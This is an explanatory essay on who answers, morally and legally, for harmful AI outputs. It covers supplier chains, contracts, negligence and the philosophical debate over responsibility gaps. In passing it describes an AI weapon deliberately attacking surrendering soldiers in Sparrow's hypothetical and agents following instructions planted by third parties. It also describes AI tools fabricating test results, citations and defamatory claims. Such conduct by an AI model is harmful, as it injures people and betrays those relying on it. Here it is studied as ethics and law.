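# Who answers for AI-generated outputs: responsibility gaps, liability and contracts between organisations

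## What it means to answer for an AI output, and who is in the chain

An AI output is anything an AI system produces, such as text, code, an image, a recommendation, or an action like placing an order. When an output is wrong and harms someone, answering for it can mean moral responsibility or legal liability. Someone is morally responsible if it is appropriate to blame or praise them, or to demand an explanation from them. They are liable if the law requires them to pay compensation or bear another legal consequence. Both are harder to settle when several organisations contributed to the output, as is usual. In 2025, for example, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references, after using a language model (a system that generates text) to help produce it.

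The AI system itself can be ruled out as the party that answers for an output. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are not legal persons anywhere, so they cannot owe anyone money, and that most philosophers deny they are moral agents. The paper's own reason for denying it is that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Others cite its lack of consciousness or understanding. Organisations can answer for an output. A company is a legal person, and the prevailing view in philosophy is that it can also deserve blame, though the paper holds that this ultimately depends on the agency of the people who work there.

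### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has at least four meanings, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. The usual list goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in the 1960s. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, summarises it as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault."

Suppose a town council asks an engineering consultancy whether an old footbridge can stay open. A junior engineer puts the inspection notes into an AI drafting product, and the resulting draft contains a sentence about a successful load test that never took place. Her job is to check the draft, but her manager has given her thirty reports to get through that afternoon, and she misses the error. The council keeps the bridge open, a plank gives way, and a walker breaks a leg.

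The false sentence helped cause the accident. It was the junior engineer's job to catch the error. Most people who heard about the thirty reports would blame the manager more than her. If anyone has to pay, it will probably be the consultancy, whose directors may never have heard of the bridge.

Causing an outcome is the easiest of the four conditions to meet. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Here the false sentence, the missed check, the council's decision and the rotten plank were together sufficient, but would not have been if any one of them were missing. Each is therefore a cause, as is the developer's decision to release a model that sometimes produces false statements. Showing that an organisation was a cause thus does little more than keep it under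 consideration.

Having a task is a forward-looking form of responsibility, because it concerns what somebody is supposed to do. Porter and colleagues think we should judge how tasks are assigned as well as how they are performed. A task should be clear, suited to its setting, compatible with the person's other duties, and achievable with the time and support available. Their example of an unachievable task is taking over a self-driving vehicle instantly. Reviewing thirty engineering reports in an afternoon is also unachievable, even if the consultancy's quality manual requires human review.

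For blame, the conditions are stricter. On Porter and colleagues' account, we can fairly ask someone for their reasons if they were a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Blame needs one thing more, which is that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care we expect people to show each other. The manager seems to meet all of this. An engineer at the company that trained the model probably could not have foreseen anything about this bridge, although she might well have foreseen false statements in general. (Where nobody meets the conditions to the degree that a harm seems to call for, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, which Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines as a mismatch between the responsibility our theories can assign and the amount our intuitions demand.)

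Liability depends on legal rules, and it can exist without blame. Porter and colleagues list causing the harm and having a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient conditions of liability. That seems slightly too neat, because under vicarious liability an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer itself took every sensible precaution. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses an example in which an NHS trust is liable for a defect in an AI tool it bought from someone else. The trust is liable to the patient even if it did nothing wrong itself.

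### From the developer to the outsider

The footbridge story has five parties in it, if we count the consultancy as one.

| Party | Part in the footbridge case | What it usually knows | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the underlying AI model | The model's known weaknesses, but little about particular jobs | Training, testing, terms of access |
| Tool vendor | Builds the drafting product on that model and sells access | What the product is for; about the model, mainly what the developer discloses | The product's instructions to the model, its built-in checks and on-screen warnings |
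| Service firm | The consultancy, which uses the product to write the report | The job, the inspection notes, the cost of a mistake | Whether to use AI at all, and who checks the draft |
| Client | The council, which pays for the report and acts on it | The bridge and who crosses it; perhaps not that AI was involved | What to commission and whether to rely on it |
| Outsider | The walker | Nothing about the report | Almost nothing |

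The report is the consultancy's work product, meaning what a firm delivers to a client under a contract, whether or not AI helped to make it. "Supplier" means either the developer or the tool vendor, when the difference between them does not matter.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a similar chain and conclude that no single actor in it fully understands how the whole system works. They give three reasons why the firm using the system may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the chain. A supplier may know about the risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created the risk. Or the risk may appear only when the components run together. This third case makes fault hard to allocate, because each supplier can test its own component and truthfully report that it found nothing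 wrong. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a study of AI hiring tools, recommends that auditors identify who controls each component and test the components both separately and in combination.

The last role in Reed and colleagues' chain is the "recipient", anyone who experiences what the AI does without having had a part in producing it. This definition covers both the council and the walker. They should be distinguished for legal purposes, because the council has a contract with the consultancy, while the walker has none with anyone.

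Who is best placed to prevent a harm depends a good deal on the harm. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. This argument is persuasive for a model's general tendency to invent test results, which a developer can measure across thousands of trials but a small engineering office cannot. It is much less persuasive for the thirty reports, which no developer could have known about.

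Real supply chains are also messier than five boxes in a row. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to extract relationships between about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. The resulting network contains loops as well as chains. One company often fills several positions. OpenAI, for example, is both a developer and a tool vendor, because it trains models and runs a chatbot built on them. The documents are mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs, and they leave out private deals, so the data show who deals with whom better than they show the terms.

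Terminology also varies, so "deployer" can mean the tool vendor in one document and the vendor's customer in another. In the EU's AI Act, the main European statute on the subject, the "provider" is roughly the party that develops an AI system, and the "deployer" is the party most of us would call the user, here the consultancy. Neither term matches everyday use, as Reed and colleagues complain in a footnote. Yet they themselves use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular purpose, which here is the tool vendor.

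"Provider" can also refer to different parties. A vendor that sells a drafting product under its own name will normally be the provider of that product under the Act, even if it trained no model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company further down the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system (one for a sensitive use such as hiring) if it substantially modifies that system. The advantage of "developer", "tool vendor" and "service firm" is that they describe what a party does and have no statutory meaning.

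### Contract and tort

Liability in private law comes mainly from contract and tort. Parties choose their contract duties, such as the consultancy's promise to give the council a report and the council's promise to pay a fee. People owe tort duties to others in general, whether or not they chose them, such as the duty not to injure someone through carelessness. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) also distinguishes duties a party takes on from duties the law imposes.

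The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it published a legal statement on AI harms, which concludes mainly that existing English law can generally deal with them. The statement does not bind any court, but it deserves some weight because courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), contract will generally be the primary basis for allocating liability among the parties within an AI supply chain, and the law of negligence will often apply where there is no relevant contract.

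The footbridge chain contains three contracts: developer with tool vendor, tool vendor with consultancy, and consultancy with council. If the council suffers a loss, it can claim from the consultancy, which can then try to recover from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer. Each claim depends on the promises in that one contract, so any of the four parties may be left bearing the loss. The council cannot normally sue the developer for breach of contract, because the developer promised the council nothing.

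The walker is not a party to any of the three contracts. A contract gets its force from the agreement of the people who made it, and she agreed to nothing and received nothing in return. She cannot normally sue on the consultancy's promise to the council to take care over the report, because it was not made to her. (Porter and colleagues mention very limited exceptions, which probably include contracts that expressly give an outsider the right to enforce them.) The consultancy and the council also cannot normally limit her claim by agreeing to cap the consultancy's liability at its fee, since any two firms could then cancel their duties to everyone else by agreement.

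She can sue in tort, specifically for negligence, which has four elements. The defendant owed her a duty of care; the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable person doing the same work; the breach caused her harm; and the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Her claim against the consultancy looks promising, because a competent engineer can foresee that a false statement about a load test may lead to somebody falling through a bridge.

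A claim against the developer is much harder. Freshfields reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models are, in most circumstances, less likely to be liable for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or that nobody had tested properly. Causation may also be difficult to prove, because English courts generally ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that can be very hard to establish when the system is opaque.

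A broken leg is easier to claim for than a purely financial loss. Suppose the draft instead describes a failed load test that never took place, the council closes a sound bridge, and the kiosk at the far end loses a summer's trade. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* explains that a negligence claim for purely financial loss needs a "special relationship" between the parties. Roughly, one side must have taken on responsibility for the advice and the other must have reasonably relied on it. The kiosk owner never saw the report, so would struggle to show reliance. Since so many AI outputs are words and figures, which mostly do harm by costing people money, this restriction probably matters more to outsiders than the general language of negligence suggests. Where no contract, fault or special rule makes anyone else pay, the taskforce says "the risk of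 harm lies where it falls", meaning that the person who suffered the harm bears the loss.

Within the chain, the wording of the contracts largely determines who answers for an output, and four kinds of term are common. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is or will be true, such as that a report meets its specification. A disclaimer is a term or notice stating that a party does not promise that outputs are accurate or fit for a purpose. A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other, often to the fees paid over twelve months. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, such as a claim that an output infringes copyright.

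Suppose the consultancy ends up owing £400,000 over the bridge, and it pays the tool vendor £3,000 a year under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. Even if the vendor plainly broke a warranty, the consultancy can recover at most £3,000 and must bear the rest itself. If the contract also contains an effective disclaimer of accuracy, the consultancy may have no broken promise to sue on, and would then bear the full £400,000.

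## The argument that sometimes nobody is responsible

The law always settles who pays for the footbridge accident, even if it leaves the walker to bear her own loss, but there may be nobody who deserves blame. In the original story, the manager who allowed one afternoon for thirty reports is easy to blame. But suppose the consultancy had given its engineer plenty of time, she had checked the draft carefully, and the inspection notes had mentioned a load test planned for that week, so that most competent engineers would have let the sentence through. The walker would still have broken her leg because of a statement that no honest engineer would have made up, but it would be hard to name anybody who did wrong.

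### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that there can be cases where nobody is responsible is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility follows control. A device's operating manual describes what the device will do, and an operator who uses it on those terms takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

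Machines that learn do not fit this picture. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. Some machines learn as they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control what they do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So for some of the harms that these machines cause, nobody is responsible.

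Matthias adapts the knowledge and control conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely between alternatives on the basis of those facts. Holding her responsible would be unjust unless she meets both conditions.

Most of the paper argues that the makers of learning machines cannot meet these conditions. In one example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run. But it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a particular afternoon, because they have changed their own settings since it installed them. It also could not have removed the error in advance,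 because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn.

An expert who supervised the machine would restore control, but Matthias thinks this is often impossible. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

The paper contains almost no argument for the premise that the machine cannot be responsible. According to a footnote, the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Matthias's *From coder to creator* (2009) even proposes criteria for ascribing purely legal responsibility to such machines.

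Matthias says in another footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. He concludes that the manufacturer can be neither morally responsible nor liable. The conclusion about liability does not follow, because an organisation can be liable without being to blame, as under vicarious liability. The premises support, at most, a gap in moral responsibility and in the kinds of liability that depend on fault.

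Matthias also accepts that some harms have never had a responsible party. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. This raises the question of why the lift is a gap and not just an accident. Da Silva finds some merit in a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a gap only if something that is at least a minimal agent does the act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A storm does not meet these conditions because it is not an agent of any kind. The invented load test comes closer to meeting them, since an engineer who made one up would certainly be responsible for it, but it is doubtful whether a drafting product is even a minimal agent.

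### Sparrow's version

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons by considering in turn each party that might be held responsible. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not mistaken its target, and it has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

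The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, Sparrow argues, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. (AI suppliers' disclaimers rest on much the same idea.) And if the system really makes its own choices, blaming the programmers for them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

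The commander looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow concedes that the same may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. The officer escapes responsibility only if the machine chooses its targets in some stronger sense, and Sparrow admits that the precise nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious".

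Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be responsible, an argument Matthias left out. He argues that to be responsible is to be a proper target for punishment or reward, and that punishment must make its target suffer in a way we would regret if the target turned out to be innocent. Destroying the aircraft would not punish it. Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for them.

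Sparrow argues that an army cannot fight justly unless someone can answer for the deaths it causes, because we owe this to the people it kills and to their families. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

Language models are unpredictable, but few people would say that a drafting product chose to lie about a load test in the way that Sparrow's aircraft chose to bomb prisoners. On Sparrow's own reasoning, then, the consultancy resembles the officer with the artillery. But he also notes that giving a human the final decision does not remove the difficulty if that human depends on information from an AI. A fighter pilot with only a few seconds to decide may fire because a display wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile, and we may hesitate to blame him. The engineer who signs a report based on a plausible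 draft is in much the same position, although she usually has more time.

### Retribution, and four kinds of gap

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separates the wish for compensation from the wish to see someone punished, which Matthias does not. Danaher thinks compensation gaps are fairly easy to close, because lawmakers can make companies pay without proof of fault or set up a fund for victims. Finding someone who deserves punishment is much harder. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit, and robots will cause more harm as they do more. Robots cannot deserve punishment, and their makers seldom will, because on Danaher's account deserving it requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Even if the makers deserve some blame, it is divided among a large team and is too slight to match the gravity of the harm. People will therefore want a culprit and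 find none, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a man's neighbours that he is a convicted child abuser, and they drive him out. Compensation might help him move house. He will probably also want someone punished, but an engineer who adjusted the model's general behaviour is a poor candidate.

A strict retributivist, who believes in punishing people exactly as much as they deserve, could reply that there is no gap, since no guilty person has gone unpunished. Danaher accepts this but warns that people may still punish a scapegoat, or lose confidence in the legal system when there is no culprit. Da Silva distinguishes retribution gaps from responsibility gaps. This seems right, because a shortage of people who are responsible is different from an unsatisfied urge to punish.

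Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has focused too much on blame and distinguish four gaps. An invented case can illustrate all four. A city's benefits office buys an AI system that assesses claims and writes the decision letters. One letter stops a woman's payments because of earnings from a job she never had.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits case |
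| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody could have predicted this error |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to another person | The caseworker who signed the letter cannot tell the woman why it mentions a job |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain and justify its conduct to the public | Councillors ask how the system reached its decision, and the contractor that built it will not disclose how it works |
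| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | The tool vendor's product manager sincerely believes that faster letters are the whole of her job |

These gaps have different causes. Learning systems contribute to the culpability gap by making outcomes harder to foresee, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before AI. Public accountability can fail for purely commercial reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems they ran for some US states. A government could narrow this gap by requiring disclosure in the contract, even if nobody understood the technology any better.

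"Gap" covers very different situations here. The product manager neglects a duty, and if she ought to have known about it, she may well be to blame. In that case, the gap in active responsibility comes with someone to blame, so the culpability gap shrinks. Da Silva objects that grouping the four gaps together invites confusion, because closing one can leave another open. If the city obtains a full technical explanation of the letter, the woman may still find nobody to blame. That is true, but she might reasonably care more about the explanation, because she needs it to get her payments back.

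### Predicting one false citation, and predicting some

In 2023 Matthias said, in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss". But his original argument does not transfer easily to generative AI, because he wrote about machines that keep learning after delivery. Most language models are trained by the developer and then keep the same parameters until the next release.

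Recent papers give other reasons for thinking that nobody is in control. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), we can describe a model's tendencies in aggregate but cannot easily say why it chose a particular word, and none of the many parties involved controls what it outputs in a given situation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The developer cannot predict what an agent will do, and neither can the user who gave it the task, since the agent may make mistakes or follow instructions that a third party has planted. Harm is even harder to foresee when a system has many possible uses. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) observes that the maker of a medical diagnostic tool can anticipate specific harms better than the maker of a general-purpose system can.

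Errors are much easier to predict across many outputs than in a particular one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 citations from a model is false and that the errors are independent. A report with 20 citations then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.995²⁰). A firm that produces fifty such reports a year should expect about five false citations among the thousand, and the chance of having none is below 1% (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). If the firm's partners know the error rate, they cannot claim that they didn't foresee false citations, even though nobody could have said in advance which ones would be false.

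This argument still applies as models improve, but to fewer outputs. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, notes that rates of hallucination (plausible but false output) fall from release to release. It argues that hallucination is nevertheless inherent in how these models generate text, and that engineers cannot find and patch it as they would a bug.

Matthias anticipated the appeal to statistics and dismissed it in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so he considers the statistic "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because we do not usually demand a guarantee before we hold people responsible for the risks they take. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver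 with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure or have known when it would come, but the chapter still holds him responsible because he knew it might happen and chose to drive.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) takes a similar line on lawyers who filed documents containing invented cases and then blamed the "black box". Fabrication, on this account, is a foreseeable engineering risk. (The law has its own tests of foreseeability. DLA Piper (2026) describes a Californian statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them present evidence on what was foreseeable.)

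Anyone who can foresee the kind of error must answer for the decision to take the risk, but whether they are to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If the driver has gone ten years without a seizure, takes his medication and has his doctor's permission to drive, he can still foresee the same kind of accident, but blaming him seems harsh. A firm that looks up every citation but misses an error because the legal database is wrong is in his position, while a firm that looks up nothing is more like a driver who ignores his doctor.

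Checking also restores some control. The lift's decisions take effect at once, and the cancer program is used where there is no expert, but a false citation usually does little harm until somebody files or publishes it, and looking it up takes a few minutes. The firm controls what it sends out, even though it does not control what the model writes. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that people may become less vigilant when a system appears to exercise judgement, which is a real difficulty but also one that a firm can foresee.

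The premise that nobody has enough knowledge or control is therefore usually wrong when the error is a false citation in work product. It is more plausible if checking would take as long as doing the work, as with a summary of 40,000 emails, or if nobody sees the output before it reaches an outsider. Even then, someone decided to let the system run unchecked and could usually have foreseen the kind of error that might occur. A true gap is most likely when nobody had reason to expect that kind of error, and the chapter with the epileptic driver accepts that there may be one in such cases. The careful engineer in the revised footbridge story is closer to the borderline. She had good reason to believe the sentence, but load tests normally leave records, and she could have asked to see them.

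### Who asserts what a chatbot says?

When a chatbot talks directly to customers and says something false, it can even be unclear whether anyone has asserted it. On a common view, asserting something commits you to its truth. If a clerk tells you that the bank is open on Sundays and you find the doors locked, you can ask her to explain herself, because she made that commitment to you. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), argues that we cannot describe what chatbots do without words such as "state" and "promise", which imply that somebody has taken on a commitment. The chatbot seems incapable of having one, and Löhr thinks that often no human has it either. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

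Several philosophers deny that the chatbot can assert anything. One reason, which Löhr quotes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), is that an asserter may have to be open to sanctions, so that losing credibility is bad for her. On this view, present language models have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the claim that the models cannot learn or understand causal relations. That is a shakier basis, because better models may not have that limit. The argument from sanctions would still apply to a more capable model, unless it had also acquired interests.

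*Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even if chatbots could assert things, it would not follow that they could apologise. A chatbot can produce "I am sorry" because its training data contain a lot of first-person language, but repeating that language does not give it first-person beliefs, so a customer who wants a real apology has to get it from somebody else.

The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy through which a person or company speaks. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. A natural answer is that the airport makes the assertion in both cases.

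Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa, your contract is with Amazon. But he imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner, and whose manual warns that this will take time. If it wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, Löhr says, it makes no sense to resent Amazon, which had no control over the remark. Either nobody has said anything, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot. He prefers the second option. Williams and Bayne (2024) also look for a middle way in *Chatting with Bots*, and class chatbots as "proto-assertors".

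Löhr's objection to the proxy account seems to treat being committed to a statement as the same thing as being to blame for its falsehood. A shop whose leaflet shows the wrong price because of a printer's mistake has still stated that price, and customers can expect the shop to correct it, even though the shop neither controlled nor foresaw the mistake. A company can likewise commit itself to what a chatbot tells customers about its refund policy by inviting them to ask the chatbot questions. It is much less plausible that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot vouches for every remark it makes about history or the weather, particularly if the chatbot carries a notice that answers may be wrong. In that case, perhaps nobody asserts the remark until a user repeats it as true.

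The footbridge report is an easier case. It was debatable whether anyone had asserted the sentence about the load test when the drafting product generated it, but the consultancy did assert it by delivering the report to the council.

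## Replies to the argument: deny the gap, fill it or accept it

The consultancy falsely asserted that the load test took place, but it does not follow that anyone is to blame. Matthias's argument implies that nobody may be responsible in the revised footbridge story, where the engineer was careful. Some philosophers deny that. Others accept the gap and look for somebody who could fill it, and a few think we can live with gaps or even welcome them. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman similarly distinguishes writers who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think we should be concerned.

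### Control over the risk

Matthias's argument depends on the premise that neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine has enough control over it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the user does. In his main example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

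Himmelreich deliberately uses a demanding definition of control. A person controls whether something happens if there is an order she could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave the order and would not happen if she didn't. By this standard, the commander does not control whether these particular soldiers die, since in similar circumstances the same order might have led the drone to bomb somebody else, or nobody. But he does control whether there is a drone in the area that might bomb somebody. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome", and thinks that controlling it gives the commander all the control he needs to be answerable for taking the risk.

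Himmelreich supports this with two other examples. In the first, a killer has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He has no control over which one dies, but that does not excuse him. Since the commander, unlike the killer, may not have bad intentions, Himmelreich also describes the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and one of the rangers die. The team head meant well and may have made the right decision, but people can still ask her to justify it.

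The consultancy is in much the same position. It controls whether AI drafts its reports and how thoroughly anyone checks them, even though it cannot control whether a draft contains a particular false sentence.

The difficulty is that the probabilistic outcome in the drone case covers everything that could happen, because once the drone is on patrol it will bomb some targets or none. Controlling this outcome therefore amounts to controlling whether to send the drone. If the consultancy must answer for every possible result of using its drafting product, it must answer for kinds of error that nobody has seen. If it must answer only for reasonably likely results, there is still a responsibility gap for freak errors. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count, and when a commander also deserves blame. He does argue that anyone can foresee that mistakes will happen,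 and that we expect more foresight from people when the stakes are higher. This argument is convincing for invented test results, but less so for an entirely new kind of failure.

Another objection is that the commander is surely responsible for these deaths, and not just for a risk of deaths. Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true: that the commander did not control this particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that he is responsible for this particular bombing. Himmelreich rejects the last, but other philosophers reject one of the first two. On "tracing" theories, for example, people can be responsible for something outside their control if it results from an earlier choice they did control, which is roughly how we might judge the driver with epilepsy. Each of these options avoids Matthias's conclusion, so a defender of the gap has to find something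 wrong with all of them.

### Answering without being to blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that someone can be responsible even when nobody deserves blame. Blame is only one way of holding people responsible. We also ask them for their reasons, and we sometimes treat what they did as a sign of their character. As Da Silva explains, Tigard thinks these other practices can deal with some cases where nobody seems to be to blame.

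Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises another part of Tigard's case as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine cannot suitably be held responsible either, then the demand for someone to be responsible is illegitimate, so there is still no gap.

The second half of this dilemma seems under-argued. The walker feels that someone ought to answer for a statement that no honest engineer would have made up. The two sides disagree about whether she is right to feel this, so Tigard needs an independent reason to call her demand illegitimate. Da Silva's point that closing one gap can leave another open also applies here, since an explanation from the consultancy would not give the walker anyone to blame.

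Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, claims that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible for it, and that the real difficulty is how to deal with so many. He calls this "responsibility abundance", the opposite of a gap. By responsibility he means strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if she caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault.

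Kiener takes as his model a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes it to the parents to acknowledge his part and explain what he did, even if he can say little more than that he did his best.

To explain why, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, even if the failure was justified. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting anyone, and now that he has hit someone, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what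 we expect from such drivers, but accepts that the argument is not conclusive.

In AI cases, many people satisfy both conditions. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a car speed up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and an owner, Dan, who has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both Carol and Dan must answer for the crash, and so must any testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed to it. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to respond, but a small contribution does not excuse anyone from answering.

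How abundant responsibility is depends on how broadly we describe the harm. The developer of a general-purpose model presumably has an obligation to guard against false statements, but it is less clear that this extends to collapsing footbridges. Kiener simply assumes that everyone involved in making and using an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against the risks that normally go with it. This is more plausible for self-driving cars, whose purpose everybody knows, than for a model that might draft anything.

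A further objection is that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that it is unclear what blame would add to a fair and workable practice of making people answer, except where an inquiry revealed that somebody was at fault. But he acknowledges that this practice would be hard to establish. The walker cannot question everyone who worked on the model, the drafting product and the report, and singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

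### Taking responsibility by saying so

One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that there are gaps and asks whether a declaration alone can fill one. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had already proposed that someone could accept blame in advance for what a robot does. Kiener argues that suitably placed people can also take responsibility after the harm. The idea has some plausibility because words often change what people owe each other, as when a promise creates a duty or consent removes one.

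One objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If the consultancy neither controlled nor foresaw an error, announcing that it takes responsibility doesn't change that. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener replies that many people were already answerable, but it was unfair to single some of them out. A volunteer, he argues, gives others permission to hold him answerable, so they don't treat him unjustly by doing so.

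The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they build. They are so closely bound up with these systems that they should volunteer to take responsibility for the harm the systems cause, even when they are not to blame, just as parents apologise for a window their child has broken. This applies more naturally to developers and tool vendors than to a consultancy that pays for a subscription, although a firm that puts its name on a report is closely connected with that report. The idea is weakest as a general rule, because a close connection with something does not always create a duty to answer for it. For example, a hammer manufacturer does not have to apologise whenever a user hits their thumb.

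Suppose the consultancy announces that it takes full responsibility for the footbridge report. If it was already answerable, the announcement commits it to being the first to meet the walker, explain how the false sentence got through, and apologise. But the announcement cannot make the engineer's check careless in retrospect, because whether anyone deserves blame depends on what people did and what they knew at the time. The announcement also cannot release the tool vendor from whatever it already owed the walker.

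Agreeing to pay is different, because an insurer or a charity can agree to cover the walker's medical bills without owing her an explanation or an apology. The consultancy would still owe her an explanation even if somebody else paid all the bills. Someone can also have a moral duty to pay without being to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls this "moral liability for damages" and distinguishes it from both deserving blame and having a legal obligation to compensate. So a firm that did nothing wrong might still morally owe the walker money, whatever its contracts say.

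There are probably limits to what anyone can take responsibility for. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes Elinor Mason's proposal that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully control, such as their biases, but only where these concern their own actions. By that standard, the consultancy can take responsibility for delivering the report, but not for how the developer trained the model. People who volunteer to take responsibility may also face pressure from their superiors. Danaher cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", where the human users of an automated system take the blame although they had no say in its design. Something similar would happen if the consultancy's directors persuaded the junior engineer to take responsibility for a tool the directors had chosen.

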